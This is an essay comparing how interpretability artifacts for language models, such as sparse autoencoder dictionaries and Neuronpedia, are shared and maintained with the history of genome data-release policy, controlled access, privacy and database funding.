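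The best-known shared test is SAEBench, which Adam Karvonen and colleagues introduced in 2025. It combines eight measures, including sparse probing and how well automatic descriptions predict a latent's activity. Neuronpedia displays the results with the settings that produced them, so someone with a new dictionary can repeat the test under the same conditions. For example, Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* lists a score of 0.83 for automatic descriptions, along with the number of tokens, the passage length and the random seed.

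Scores with the same name may come from different tests. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* reports sparse probing as an average over 113 tasks, a different set from the one SAEBench uses. A difference of a few points between the two scores could come entirely from the tasks.

A shared test also has to measure the right thing. Sparse probing barely distinguishes trained neurons from untrained ones, and wider use wouldn't fix that. Tests that compare dictionaries only with each other can't show whether anyone should use a dictionary. AxBench, which Stanford researchers released in 2025, includes simpler ways to detect concepts and steer a model, and several did better than SAEs. That comparison is more useful than a ranking of SAEs to a laboratory deciding what to release next.

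### When a new model replaces the old one

A new genome assembly describes the same species as the old one, but an interpretability researcher who moves from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 is studying a different object. At each layer, the activations of Gemma 2 2B contain 2,304 numbers and those of Gemma 3 4B contain 2,560, so a direction from one model has the wrong length for the other. Matching lengths wouldn't solve this, since the number at a given position could have a different role in each model.

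The cycle is also much faster. Gemma Scope appeared in August 2024, Gemma 3 in March 2025, and Gemma Scope 2, which covers Gemma 3, in December 2025. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) had already adopted the new suite by May, but Gemma 3 was by then more than a year old.

Coverage of Gemma 4 is patchy. Chanin's *Gemma 4 SAEs* provides a dictionary of 131,000 latents for one layer of the 31B model. Neuronpedia has a page for it, but visitors can't yet run their own text through it. *Gemma-4-E2B SAE Atlas*, another independent project, set out to train a dictionary of 49,152 latents for every layer of a small Gemma 4 model and to publish each one as it finished. Neither project continues the numbering of Google's earlier releases, so researchers can't directly reuse labels from Gemma 3.

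This turnover reduces lock-in to particular latent numbers, because everyone has to start again with new ones. Things that carry over, such as file formats, tests and the habit of sampling certain layers, become more influential. A laboratory should probably worry less about choosing the perfect default dictionary than about choosing a format and a test that people may still be using three models later.

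#### Carrying labels across

The easiest case is a new version of the same model. McDougall and colleagues made the dictionaries for the chat versions of Gemma 3 by training the base models' dictionaries further on conversations. Latent 500 of a chat dictionary therefore began as latent 500 of the base one, and they say that users can compare the two directly. They don't report how often a latent's old label is still correct after the extra training.

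For different models, *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) offers a more general method. It runs both models on the same text and learns a map from the activations of model A to those of model B:

$$x_B \approx T x_A + t.$$

Here $T$ is a grid of numbers that can change the length of the list, and $t$ is a constant shift. If $d$ is the direction of a latent in model A, then $Td$ is the corresponding direction in model B. A second map, from model B back to model A, lets model A's encoder work on model B's activations, so each latent keeps its number and, in principle, its label.

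Using a small model's dictionary as the starting point for a larger model's could cut the cost of training the new dictionary by about half. But the researchers moved dictionaries between model sizes within a family, not from one generation to the next. Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 also split text into tokens differently, which makes it harder to pair their activations. The saving also doesn't measure how many labels still applied after the move.

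No published study seems to have carried labels from one generation of Gemma to the next and checked them. A simple test would be to move 1,000 labelled latents from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3, have a judging model predict from each old label which passages activate the moved latent, and compare the results with those for freshly written labels. The test should include languages other than English, because a label can pass an English test in the new model and still be wrong about the concept. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* found that, even without any change of model, latents with labels about meaning missed that meaning up to four times as often in Serbian as in English. They also missed it more often when the same words were written in Cyrillic than in Latin script.

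Geneticists can also identify a variant without relying on its position in the genome. Factor V Leiden's position changed between assemblies, but its name within the gene, c.1601G>A, is the same in both. Such names can change too. Older papers call the protein change R506Q instead of Arg534Gln because the numbering started at a different point. ClinVar therefore also gives the variant a permanent number, 642, and lists its positions under that number.

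Neuronpedia could do something similar for concepts. An entry for flattery could have a permanent number, a set of test passages in several languages, and a list of the latents, neurons or other directions that best detect flattery in each model. When Gemma 5 is released, someone would have to run the passages through it and add the directions that work best to the entry. That is more work than adding an offset to a position, but it would still be possible if the field had stopped using latents by then.

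## Governance: who releases, on what terms, and who maintains the result

Governance here means deciding what to release, when, on what terms, and who will maintain the shared resource afterwards. A permanent entry for flattery, for example, would help researchers only if somebody were still updating it when Gemma 5 came out. Genome scientists spent much of the 1990s arguing about when to release data. They later had to reconsider their terms because pooled data they had thought safe could reveal who took part in a study. They still have no reliable way to pay for maintenance.

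### How daily release began

The Bermuda Principles of 1996 called for Human Genome Project laboratories to put new human DNA sequence online, preferably every day. Most biologists at the time shared data only when they published a paper. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) traces the idea to the researchers who studied the nematode worm *C. elegans*.

Sydney Brenner started the worm project in Cambridge in the 1960s. The work was slow and produced few papers at first, so researchers kept each other informed through visits, workshops and a newsletter called the *Worm Breeder's Gazette*. In 1983 Brenner's colleague John Sulston began a physical map, which shows where overlapping fragments of DNA lie along the chromosomes. One laboratory could make the map, but Sulston needed the other worm laboratories to work out which fragments contained which genes, so he sent out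 the map before it was finished. At first he mailed magnetic tapes, and he often had to wait a month or more to share his progress. By 1995 the internet allowed daily sharing.

The worm researchers shared their data so early because other people found errors by using it, and laboratories that could see each other's progress were less likely to do the same work twice. Scientists hunting for human disease genes, however, were racing each other, and some kept data and materials from rivals even after publishing. In 1992 the project's American funders gave their laboratories six months to release data, partly to let them check it and apply for patents.

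In February 1996 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, invited about 50 scientists and administrators to a meeting in Bermuda. Sulston and Robert Waterston, who led the American half of the worm project, proposed using that project's rules for the human genome. Laboratories would post any assembled stretch of more than 1,000 letters on their own websites, preferably daily, and send finished sequence to the public databases immediately.

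The main objection to daily release was that the data would be bad. One participant said people were uncomfortable with "baring their soul on a nightly basis." Maynard Olson, who had mapped the yeast genome and boycotted the meeting, thought that a laboratory needed more than 24 hours to find out whether its machine was running properly. Craig Venter, who had not yet founded Celera, also opposed applying the rule to every laboratory. Sulston replied that the daily postings were only a "prerelease" that people could ignore and did not affect the quality of the finished sequence.

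Patents later became another reason for daily release. In 1991 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) applied for patents on hundreds of gene fragments whose function nobody knew. A public sequence counts as prior art, which makes it much harder for anyone to patent it as a new invention. The scientists in Bermuda mostly did not object to patents on genes with a known use. These patents remained possible in the United States because inventors had a year after publication to apply.

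Some companies wanted openness too. The drug company Merck worried that broad patents on gene fragments would hinder its own research, so it paid Waterston's laboratory to produce fragments and put them in the public database within 48 hours. The laboratory had released about 163,000 sequences by August 1995. Google and Alibaba may also have a commercial motive for releasing interpretability artifacts, since good tools make their open-weight models more attractive to developers.

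### Money and exclusion as enforcement

The participants endorsed the principles by a show of hands, but most of them couldn't commit their funders. The principles took hold because NIH and the Wellcome Trust paid for 90% of the human sequencing, and both made rapid release a condition of their grants within months. NIH could not ban patents, because American law lets universities patent what they discover with federal money. It discouraged patents instead and told laboratories it would monitor them.

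Germany's conflicting policy let its researchers keep data confidential for up to six months, then gave a group of German companies three months of privileged access. In March 1997 the American funders wrote to the German research ministry that a country with such restrictions was not really participating in the Human Genome Project. By the 1998 meeting the ministry had exempted its human sequencing laboratories from the policy. Years later, the ministry said it couldn't trace any patent to the privileged access.

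In 1998 the American funders and the Wellcome Trust sent a similar letter, with a less explicit threat, to Ken-ichi Matsubara, a leading Japanese genome scientist. They complained that Japan's funding agency was holding back finished sequence for review. The agency let its scientists follow the principles without changing its written rules. China joined in 1999 on the condition that it follow the principles.

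Even so, few laboratories released data every day. In 1997 some released it only quarterly, and Jones and colleagues describe the daily standard as partly an aspiration. A rule from the 1997 meeting may have been more practical. Laboratories reserved regions of the genome in advance to avoid duplicating work, and the new rule limited each laboratory's reservations to about three times the sequence it had released the year before. A laboratory that had released 10 million letters could reserve about 30 million, so one that held data back would lose regions to other laboratories.

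### Credit for data that others publish

Early release lets someone else publish the most interesting findings first. Celera, for example, used the public project's data in its own genome sequence. At a 2003 Wellcome Trust meeting in Fort Lauderdale, Florida, participants agreed that producers of large shared datasets would release them early, users would credit the producers, and funders would support both. The agreement relied on etiquette and peer pressure, with no formal penalty for users who ignored it.

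A 2009 workshop in Toronto made the arrangement more specific. Producers would publish a *marker paper*, a short citable description of the dataset and the analyses they planned to do themselves. They could ask others to hold off publishing analyses of the whole dataset, ideally for no more than a year. Anyone could publish on other questions immediately. The pig genome consortium followed this advice in *Pig genome sequence*, which sets out the consortium's plans for analysis and publication.

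| Policy | When data become public | Protection for producers |
|---|---|---|
| American funders (1992) | Within six months | Time to check data and seek patents |
| Bermuda (1996) | Preferably daily | None in the original text |
| Fort Lauderdale (2003) | Rapidly, before publication | Credit from users |
| Toronto (2009) | Before publication, for large reference datasets | First analysis of the whole dataset, ideally for up to a year |
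| European Reference Genome Atlas pilot | On first publication, or after two years at most | Optional embargo on public release |

The last row comes from *The European Reference Genome Atlas*, which describes a project to sequence Europe's plants, animals and other species. Its members share data with each other as soon as they have them, but each team can delay public release. This policy is much less strict than Bermuda, and small teams that depend on a few papers would probably find it easier to accept.

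In interpretability, the closest match to the Bermuda approach is the independent project that publishes each dictionary for a small Gemma 4 model as soon as that dictionary is finished. A marker paper, which lists the analyses a team hopes to publish first, could make early release safer for academics. Companies need this protection less because their researchers can finish a paper before releasing anything.

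### Why geneticists closed some of their data

The Bermuda Principles covered sequences from a few anonymous donors. Later projects collected DNA from thousands of patients along with their diagnoses. To protect the patients, researchers restricted access to individual records but published pooled results, such as the share of patients with each variant.

In 2008 Homer, Szelinger and colleagues, in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, showed that pooled results can reveal who is in the pool. Their method compares a person's DNA with the pool and with the general population at many sites. At site $j$ it calculates

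$$D_j = |y_j - p_j| - |y_j - m_j|,$$

where $y_j$ is the share of the person's own two copies that have a variant (0, 0.5 or 1), $p_j$ is its frequency in the population and $m_j$ is its frequency in the pool. $D_j$ is positive if the person is closer to the pool.

Suppose that a variant has a frequency of 0.3 in the population and that a man has it on both copies. If he is one of 100 patients in a study and the other 99 match the population on average, the expected frequency in the pool is

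$$\frac{99 \times 0.3 + 1}{100} = 0.307,$$

so $D_j = 0.7 - 0.693 = 0.007$. This alone reveals almost nothing, because random differences between groups of 100 people are typically about 0.032. But his DNA pulls the pool slightly towards him at every site. For variants this common the pull averages about 0.003. Over 10,000 independent sites the pulls add up to about 30, while the random differences partly cancel and add up to only about $\sqrt{10{,}000} \times 0.032 = 3.2$. His presence is then obvious. In their experiments, Homer and colleagues detected people who had contributed less than 0.1% of the DNA in a mixture.

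The method works only for someone who already has the man's genetic data, but that person could learn that he was in a group of patients with a particular disease. NIH and the Wellcome Trust responded by ending public access to pooled results from the studies they funded. Researchers then had to apply for the results, an arrangement known as controlled access.

*Public Access to Genome-Wide Data* (Church, Heeney and colleagues, 2009) collected five reactions to this decision. George Church, a geneticist at Harvard, argued that restrictions would exclude the outsiders most likely to have new ideas, and that nobody could guarantee anonymity anyway. He wanted to recruit volunteers who agreed to full disclosure after getting a perfect score on a test of the consent form. Martin Bobrow of Cambridge preferred to keep the restrictions for now and make re-identifying people a punishable offence.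 An international consortium proposed giving researchers a single permit for many databases and revoking it if they broke the rules.

In November 2018, NIH reopened access to pooled results, ten years after closing it within weeks of a single paper. According to *Potential risks and solutions for sharing genome summary data from African populations*, people NIH consulted generally thought that the benefits of open access outweighed the risks. The new policy still allows restrictions for groups that the results might stigmatise.

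Individual records remain under controlled access, and getting them is slow. *Genomics and Privacy* points out that open data require almost no effort beyond the download, for small and large laboratories alike, while controlled data can require an ethics board's approval before the application begins. *Barriers to accessing public cancer genomic data* reports that approval takes two to three months on average and up to six in complicated cases. *Practical Barriers and Ethical Challenges in Genetic Data Sharing* describes a survey of people who had used NIH's main controlled database, in which 37.5% had waited less than three months and another 37.5% three to four.

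These delays are for one database, and they get much worse when a project needs data from several countries. *Genomic data sharing in research across Europe* describes a 2025 test in which researchers requested cancer data from institutions in several European countries. After more than two years, most of the participating sites had not provided the data. Some wanted more documents, others had stricter ethics reviews, and one Danish institution did not respond.

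Controlled access also lets the controller exclude people for reasons unrelated to why access was first restricted. For national security reasons, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) barred institutions in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela from its controlled databases as of April 4, 2025. In December 2025, NIH proposed a broader policy for controlled data that would include these restrictions.

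### Groups that refused to take part

Privacy rules protect individuals, but a study can also affect a whole group. In 1991 the geneticist Luca Cavalli-Sforza and several colleagues proposed what became the Human Genome Diversity Project, which would collect DNA from hundreds of populations worldwide. They were particularly interested in small, isolated groups that might soon merge with their neighbours. They hoped to learn about human history and to correct the field's focus on people of European descent.

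Many Indigenous organizations opposed the diversity project. The World Council of Indigenous Peoples called it the "vampire project," and the 1993 Mataatua Declaration, which Indigenous representatives adopted in New Zealand, called for a halt until Indigenous peoples had discussed, understood and approved its implications. Critics said that scientists wanted to preserve the DNA of threatened peoples without doing much to help the peoples themselves. They also worried that findings about ancestry could undermine land claims and that companies would patent Indigenous peoples' genes. In 1995 NIH received a patent on a cell line from a Hagahai man in Papua New Guinea, which it gave up the next year. The cell line was unrelated to the diversity project, but the patent made these fears about patenting much harder to dismiss.

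The organizers drafted a protocol that required consent from the group as well as each person. This raised the difficult question of who can speak for a group. The project never got the funding for its original plan, but a smaller collection of cell lines from just over 1,000 people in about 50 populations became available in 2002, and geneticists still use it.

Daily release would not have answered these objections, because it would have given the companies that the critics distrusted even faster access to the data. *Bermuda 2.0* (Reardon, Ankeny and colleagues, 2016) makes the related point that open data don't guarantee that everyone can use them equally or afford the resulting treatments.

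### Who pays for upkeep

After a map is finished, someone has to correct it, host it and answer questions about it. The Genome Reference Consortium does this work for the human reference genome. Its founding members were a few large institutes in Britain and the United States that had helped to produce or store the original sequence. Anyone can report a suspected error to the consortium, whose curators investigate it and decide whether to issue a correction. The members are fairly stable institutions with public or charitable funding, and they need an accurate reference for their own work.

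The Allen Institute relied on one donor, Paul Allen, who started it with $100 million and pledged another $300 million in 2012. His money let the institute build an atlas before anyone had shown that researchers would use it, and run the website without charging them. The institute continued after Allen's death in 2018, with a growing share of its money coming from government grants. Few atlases can count on finding such a donor or keeping one interested.

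Most biological databases rely on grants that last a few years. Funders like to pay for new research, and maintaining a working database produces little of it. The Arabidopsis Information Resource, the main database for the most studied plant in genetics, lost its US National Science Foundation support in 2013. It survived by charging for subscriptions, which give immediate access to new material that everyone else gets after a year.

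FlyBase, the equivalent for fruit flies, had a more sudden crisis. In May 2025 the US government cancelled most of Harvard's federal research grants in a political dispute with the university, including the grant that supported FlyBase. Harvard laid off some of the team, and FlyBase asked the laboratories that use it to contribute money. The dispute had nothing to do with FlyBase's usefulness. A resource that thousands of researchers depend on can therefore fail because of where its staff work.

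Reardon and colleagues ask who will pay to store and curate the growing amount of genetic data. Curation is usually the harder part, and the same is true for language models. Neuronpedia had about 4 terabytes of public data in 2025. At a typical cloud price of 2 cents per gigabyte per month, storing it would cost about $80 a month. Renting one GPU at $2 an hour, so that visitors can run their own text through a model, would cost about $1,460 a month. A single engineer would cost several times more than both combined.

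### What laboratories choose to open

No funder of open interpretability has the leverage that NIH and the Wellcome Trust had. A foundation can require a university team to publish its sparse autoencoders (SAEs) as a condition of a grant, but Google paid for Gemma Scope with its own money and owns the underlying model. Excluding Google from a joint project would exclude the main contributor. Companies like Google therefore make most release decisions alone.

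Companies that release interpretability artifacts first choose which model to open. Google and Alibaba have mapped models whose weights were already public, and the trained natural language autoencoders that Anthropic released are also for open models, not for Claude. So outsiders have received the most material about models that companies had already decided were safe to share.

OpenAI made a partial exception in 2024, when it trained an SAE on GPT-4, a closed model. Willison (2024), in *Extracting Concepts from GPT-4*, quotes OpenAI's claim to have found 16 million patterns that people could often interpret. But visitors to OpenAI's viewer could see only 65,536 latents, according to a note there that Willison also quotes. That is about 0.4% of the total if the note applies to the largest dictionary. The viewer showed how these latents responded to a public collection of text instead of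 OpenAI's own training data.

Even a random 0.4% of the latents would be enough to estimate how often latents are easy to understand, but it would be of little use to someone looking for a particular concept, because a concept with a single latent would have only about a 1 in 250 chance of being included. Without the weights of GPT-4 or the SAE, nobody outside the company could look for the missing latents or test the published ones by changing them.

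A laboratory can also stop maintaining what it releases. OpenAI presented its Microscope as a long-term resource, and Analytics India Magazine quotes the site's aim of providing "persistent, shared artefacts." When OpenAI launched the site in 2020, it planned to add more models and techniques in the coming months but did not commit to how long it would keep the site running. It added CLIP, a model that connects images with text, in 2021. By then several of the people behind Microscope had left for Anthropic or were leaving, and OpenAI put its later catalogues of language models on separate pages.

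One of those was the 2023 set of explanations for GPT-2, which covered all 307,200 of the model's neurons, according to OpenAI. Within months, a user complained that the example notebooks didn't work and that questions on the project's page had gone unanswered since May. One complaint is weak evidence, but it is what we would expect when a company treats a release as the end of a research project, because the researchers move on to the next paper and no one is responsible for maintaining what they released.

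Google can't revoke the CC-BY-4.0 licence on the Gemma Scope files, so anyone with a copy can keep using and sharing it even if Google takes the originals down. But the licence doesn't oblige Google to fix errors, answer questions or produce SAEs for the next Gemma model.

#### Neuronpedia and NDIF

Neuronpedia takes over some of this work. It began as a place to look up GPT-2's neurons, and for a while it was a game in which players wrote explanations for them. *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025) reports that players submitted more than 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. The site dropped the game in early 2024 to concentrate on tools for researchers.

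On March 31, 2025, Lin made the site's code and data public. The data covered 11 models, with more than 50 million explanations and 3 billion recorded activations. Until then, the site's few engineers could build only so much, which limited its collaborations with researchers. Now anyone can run a private copy, add a new kind of dictionary or contribute improvements to the main site. Preparing the code took about two months, during which the team postponed most other major changes.

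Open code also protects users if the site closes, because someone else could restart it. Lin warned, however, that the code might not be documented well enough for others to use, which he called the biggest risk. Whoever restarted the site would also need money for GPUs and staff. Neuronpedia's funders in 2025 were mainly charities concerned with risks from AI, so its finances resemble those of a biological database more than those of the Allen Institute.

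OpenAI has also worked with the site on a viewer for a language model designed to be easier to interpret, as described in Neuronpedia's *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*. A common host is convenient for visitors and saves each company from running its own site, but losing that one small organization would affect the whole field.

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a public alternative for a different task. Researchers at Northeastern University run it with a $9 million grant from the National Science Foundation. It keeps large open-weight models loaded on shared computers so that researchers can experiment on them remotely:

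1. A researcher writes ordinary code that names a place in the model and describes what to read or change there.
2. NDIF's software turns the code into a list of operations and sends it to the server.
3. The server runs the model, carries out the operations and sends back only the results that the researcher asked for.

NDIF lets many researchers share one loaded copy of a model that is too large for a single GPU, so they don't each need the hardware to run it. Its main weakness is again its dependence on a grant. It is also limited to models whose owners let it have the weights. But its design shows that researchers can study and change a model's activations without having a copy of the model.

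### The case for withholding

Companies have several reasons not to release artifacts for their best models. One is that knowledge of a model's internals can help people defeat its safeguards as well as improve them. This argument is strongest for closed models. Anyone can already alter the weights of an open-weight model, so only the additional risk from the artifact matters.

Trade secrets are another reason to withhold an SAE. Its size reveals how many numbers the model's activations contain, and its latents hint at the training data. Companies have some grounds for caution, since even ordinary access can reveal more than they intend. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the complete final layer of two older OpenAI models through the company's public interface for less than $20. But keeping a layer's size secret is a weak reason to withhold a safety finding, and a company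 could protect its best methods while still letting outsiders test whether the model has a hidden goal.

The third reason is privacy. Pages about latents usually show text that activates them, and a company's training data may include personal information or text that it has no right to republish. OpenAI avoided this by showing public text instead. But a latent for something common in the private data and rare in the public text might then look inactive or get a misleading label.

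Removing the passages may not be enough. Homer and colleagues showed that pooled genetic results were less safe than geneticists had thought, and an SAE is also a kind of summary of its training data. A company could check by training two SAEs, one with a particular set of documents and one without, and testing whether an outsider could tell which was which. Geneticists have begun to worry about AI models for a similar reason. The University of Pittsburgh notes that NIH has restricted the use of its controlled data for generative AI models, which can memorise their training data and reveal it to users.

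The strongest criticism of withholding is that companies have a conflict of interest, because the outside research they prevent might show that a profitable model is unsafe. In 2024 Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that auditors can't assess a model rigorously if they can only send prompts and read the answers. With access to the model's internals, auditors could search for failures more efficiently and look for their causes. Casper and colleagues also thought that companies could limit leaks by having auditors work remotely or on site under legal agreements.

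The critics' case mainly supports giving some outsiders more access. It doesn't show that every company should publish an SAE for its best model, because an auditor can examine the activations without everyone else having them. How to choose the outsiders is still an open question.

### Staged and controlled access

A company that doesn't want to publish everything has several intermediate options:

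| Access | What an outside researcher can do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to staff | Ask the company to run an analysis | The company chooses which requests to accept |
| Remote reading | Run text through the model and read its activations | Researchers can't test causes |
| Remote experiments | Also change activations and observe the effect | The company must watch for leaks and misuse |
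| Download | Use the files in any way | The company can't reverse the decision |

The first three are forms of controlled access. In a staged release, a company moves down the table over time. For example, it might give a few auditors remote access first and publish files later if no serious problem appears.

Experience in genetics suggests that requiring approval would slow research. If approval takes three months and a company replaces its best model after six, a researcher would lose half the time when the findings matter most. A permit covering many projects, like the one geneticists proposed in 2009, would reduce the delay because a researcher would need approval only once, but it would still favour people at well-known institutions. Richer laboratories can hire staff to handle applications, while an independent researcher like the creator of a Gemma 4 dictionary might not qualify at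 all.

NIH committees, not the scientists who collected the data, decide who can use the agency's main controlled-access database. An AI company that decided who could study its own model could reject its critics or require them to get permission before publishing. An outside body such as NDIF could decide instead, using published criteria, with the company allowed to object only on narrow grounds such as security. The company would then have to trust that body with the weights or connect its own servers to it, and either would create a new target for thieves.

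Governments could require access instead. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission request access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, to evaluate it, but doesn't give university researchers the same right. For social media, the EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers apply for internal data from the largest platforms to study certain risks to society. A national regulator, not the platform, decides who qualifies. A similar rule for AI models would address the conflict of interest, though probably not the delays.

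Any restriction should have an end date, since geneticists took a decade to reopen access to pooled results. For AI companies, a natural date is when they retire a model. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, so it could let outsiders study them long after customers had stopped using them. A retired model's internals might still reveal methods used in its successors, and the company could delay access for a fixed period to reduce that risk. Somebody would also have to pay for the computers to run a model that no longer earns money.

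## Analogy: where language models differ from genomes and brains

Nobody has run a controlled trial of how openness or governance affects research on language models, so the best evidence comes from genes, mice and brain scans. Applying it to interpretability artifacts is an argument by analogy, which has the following form:

1. Genomes have properties A, B and C.
2. Language models have properties A and B.
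3. So language models probably have property C.

The argument is only as strong as the link between C and the other two properties. Celera's terms reduced research, probably because researchers couldn't easily get the sequence elsewhere. The genome's length had little to do with it, so the similarity in size between the human genome (about 3 billion letters) and Gemma 3 4B (about 4 billion parameters) is no reason to expect that restricting a sparse autoencoder (SAE) would have the same effect. To test a lesson, we can ask what made it true of genomes or brains and whether the same cause is present in language models.

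| Lesson | What it depends on | Is this true of language models? |
|---|---|---|
| Free release increases research | Researchers have no easy substitute | For closed models and complete sets of dictionaries, but less so for a single SAE |
| A partial map narrows research | Exploring costs the explorer more than it benefits them | Probably, though exploring is getting cheaper |
| One reference misrepresents others of its kind | Individuals differ | Between models, but not between copies of one model |
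| The choice of units affects the findings | An atlas hides differences within each unit | Yes, but anyone with the weights can divide the model again |
| Fields are slow to leave an old standard | Old data lose value after a switch | Less than in genetics, because new models keep forcing a switch |
| Funders can enforce early release | Producers need the funders' money | Rarely, because companies pay for their own maps |

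### Making, owning and copying a model

A company has to look inside its own model to find out what the model has learned, as a geneticist does with a genome, but it can also influence how the model develops. It can train the same model from several random starts, save copies throughout training, or choose a design whose parts are easier to interpret. Neuroscientists can't redesign the human brain to make it easier to study. If a company suspects that a finding is peculiar to one model, it can train another that differs in a single respect, which makes representativeness easier to check.

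The lesson on openness matters more for closed models because their owners control access to the weights. Celera could only delay access to the genes it had sequenced, since the public project was sequencing them too. No outsider can map Claude without its weights, so Anthropic could delay access to a map for as long as it wanted.

Language models can be copied exactly, which weakens the lessons on coverage and representativeness. The Allen Institute had six donated brains, and nobody can resample the tissue it used up. If Gemma Scope 2 does not cover a layer well, anyone can download the same model and map that layer themselves. Everyone who studies Gemma 3 4B also has an identical copy, so researchers don't have to align their copies as they would warp one person's brain to fit another's, at least until somebody trains the model further.

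Researchers can also remove or amplify any part of a model as often as they like, which geneticists can't do to people. That should make disputes about units easier to settle, at least when they are about what a part does.

An SAE, however, is a learned approximation, not a measurement. If a sequencing machine misreads a letter, another laboratory can find the correct one. Two SAEs can differ without either being wrong. This weakens the comparison with genome assemblies, which improve from version to version because curators correct errors. Brain parcellations are a better comparison because they too depend partly on their makers' choices.

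Some of what an SAE finds may still be stable. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that individual latents can change between training runs while the subspaces they occupy stay the same. Similarly, two surveyors can describe the same flat field using entirely different directions, one with north and east and the other with northeast and northwest. If this result holds generally, a laboratory could publish groups of latents that recur together, which would be a better shared standard than single latents.

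Finally, the developer of a language model often both studies the model and sells it, as Anthropic does. Celera sold a map of the human genome, but nobody sold the genome itself, and no one at the public project stood to lose customers over an unflattering finding. A drug company testing its own drug is a closer comparison, and it strengthens the case for independent checks. There is no public evidence that a laboratory has left an unflattering latent out of a release, but outsiders could check this only for an open model.

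### Is the map still the scarce part?

The argument for free release assumes that maps are expensive to make, which is becoming less true of labels for neurons and attention heads. In 2023, describing every neuron in GPT-2 took a lab with OpenAI's resources. In October 2026, two people published a catalogue of every neuron and attention head in two open models, and Goodfire now has automated agents that describe neurons in bulk.

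Activations are harder to collect from the largest models. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how the company collected them from Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. The company wanted one layer's activations for 3 billion tokens, which would have taken about a year with a simple setup that processed 100 tokens per second.

Goodfire instead modified an *inference server*, the software that companies use to run a model efficiently for many customers. The texts already existed, so the model only had to read them, which is much faster than writing because it can process many tokens at once. The software copied each activation to a temporary store and saved it in the background, so the model didn't have to wait for the disk. A group of eight GPUs then processed 14,000 tokens per second. With ten groups, the job took

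$$\frac{3{,}000{,}000{,}000}{10 \times 14{,}000} \approx 21{,}400 \text{ seconds},$$

or about six hours. That is around 480 GPU-hours, which would cost $960 at $2 an hour. The compressed activations take up 33 terabytes, and storing them at 2 cents per gigabyte would cost another $660 a month.

These figures exclude engineers' time and SAE training, and they cover only one layer. For a model with 60 layers, the same text would fill about 2 petabytes and cost $40,000 a month to store. A university group could probably afford to map one layer of a trillion-parameter model but not to build a suite like Gemma Scope for it.

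Cost still limits complete maps of open models, but partial maps are getting cheap. Evidence that the labels are right is becoming scarce, since a catalogue that agents write in a week could take people years to check. For closed models, the main shortage is access. If outsiders could run experiments on a closed model, they could increasingly make their own map, so a company may help them more by offering access than by publishing a finished catalogue.

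A shared map is still useful when individual maps become inexpensive to make. The cost of sequencing a human genome fell from roughly $100 million in 2001 to under $1,000 about twenty years later, and geneticists still compare nearly every new genome with a reference. If anything, they need the reference more now because there are more genomes to compare. Falling costs therefore weaken the economic case for release but strengthen the case for standards. If a hundred people each map the same layer with their own dictionary, somebody has to work out which latents correspond across the dictionaries.

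### Famous successes and disputed projects

People who look for lessons in history tend to start with successes, because those are the projects they have heard of. If 9 out of 10 famous atlases had shared their data early, that would be evidence that sharing helps only if forgotten atlases had done so less often. The studies of Celera and the engineered mice largely avoid this problem because they compare genes with other genes and mice with other mice. Stories about why the Human Genome Project succeeded don't, so it helps to look at large mapping projects with a more mixed reputation.

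#### ENCODE and the functional genome

The Encyclopedia of DNA Elements (ENCODE) project set out in 2003 to find every functional part of the human genome. *An Integrated Encyclopedia of DNA Elements in the Human Genome* (ENCODE Project Consortium, 2012) combined 1,640 datasets and reported biochemical functions for 80% of the genome. The figure was surprising because earlier studies had suggested that natural selection preserves only a small part of the genome.

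The figure depended on what counted as functional. The consortium counted any stretch of DNA if, in at least one of the 147 cell types studied, it made a defined product or displayed a reproducible biochemical signature, such as protein binding. Other definitions give very different figures. Those below come from the consortium's paper, except the range for natural selection, which is from *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome*.

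| What counts | Share of the genome |
|---|---|
| Any of the biochemical events in at least one type of cell | 80.4% |
| Cells copy it into long RNA molecules, or it belongs to a known exon | 62% |
| It lies in a region where the tested proteins bind | 8.1% |
| Natural selection preserves it | 3–15% |
| It codes for protein | 1.2% |

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but most biologists would call only the pumping its function, because hearts evolved to pump blood. Under ENCODE's definition, the thump could be a function too. *On the Immortality of Television Sets* (Graur et al., 2013) pointed out that if selection preserves less than 10% of the genome, the other 70% or so that ENCODE called functional would have to keep its function indefinitely without selection.

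*The Case for Junk DNA* (Palazzo and Gregory, 2014) made a related argument from mutations. Each child has roughly 70 to 150 new mutations, and estimates of how many harmful ones people can sustain per generation range from about 2 to 10. If a child has 100 new mutations and at most 10 are harmful, the exact letters probably matter in no more than about 10% of the genome. The paper also proposed comparing humans with onions, whose genome is about five times the size of ours. It is hard to see why an onion would need that much more functional DNA.

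Mattick and Dinger (2013) disputed the critics' case in *The extent of functionality in the human genome*. They argued that measures of conservation are circular because they assume that DNA derived from transposons (sequences that can copy themselves to new places) has no function. They also attributed the size of some large genomes to extra sets of chromosomes. That doesn't seem to explain the onion family, where, according to Palazzo and Gregory, genome sizes differ more than fourfold for other reasons.

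ENCODE later became more careful. *Perspectives on ENCODE* (Abascal, Acosta and colleagues, 2020) describes nearly a million *candidate* elements that may help to regulate genes, and *Expanded encyclopaedias of DNA elements in the human and mouse genomes* counts activities as functional only if they have a mechanistic role. The dispute continues, as *Genomic indicators of gene function* explains, but the catalogue stayed useful because the measurements didn't depend on the headline claim. Funding may have contributed to the overstatement. ENCODE had cost $288 million by 2014, according to Science (2014), and the biochemist Ford Doolittle told Gitschier in *The Philosophical Approach* that nobody would have funded the project if it had called most of the genome junk. So mapmakers can have a motive to exaggerate even if they don't own what they map.

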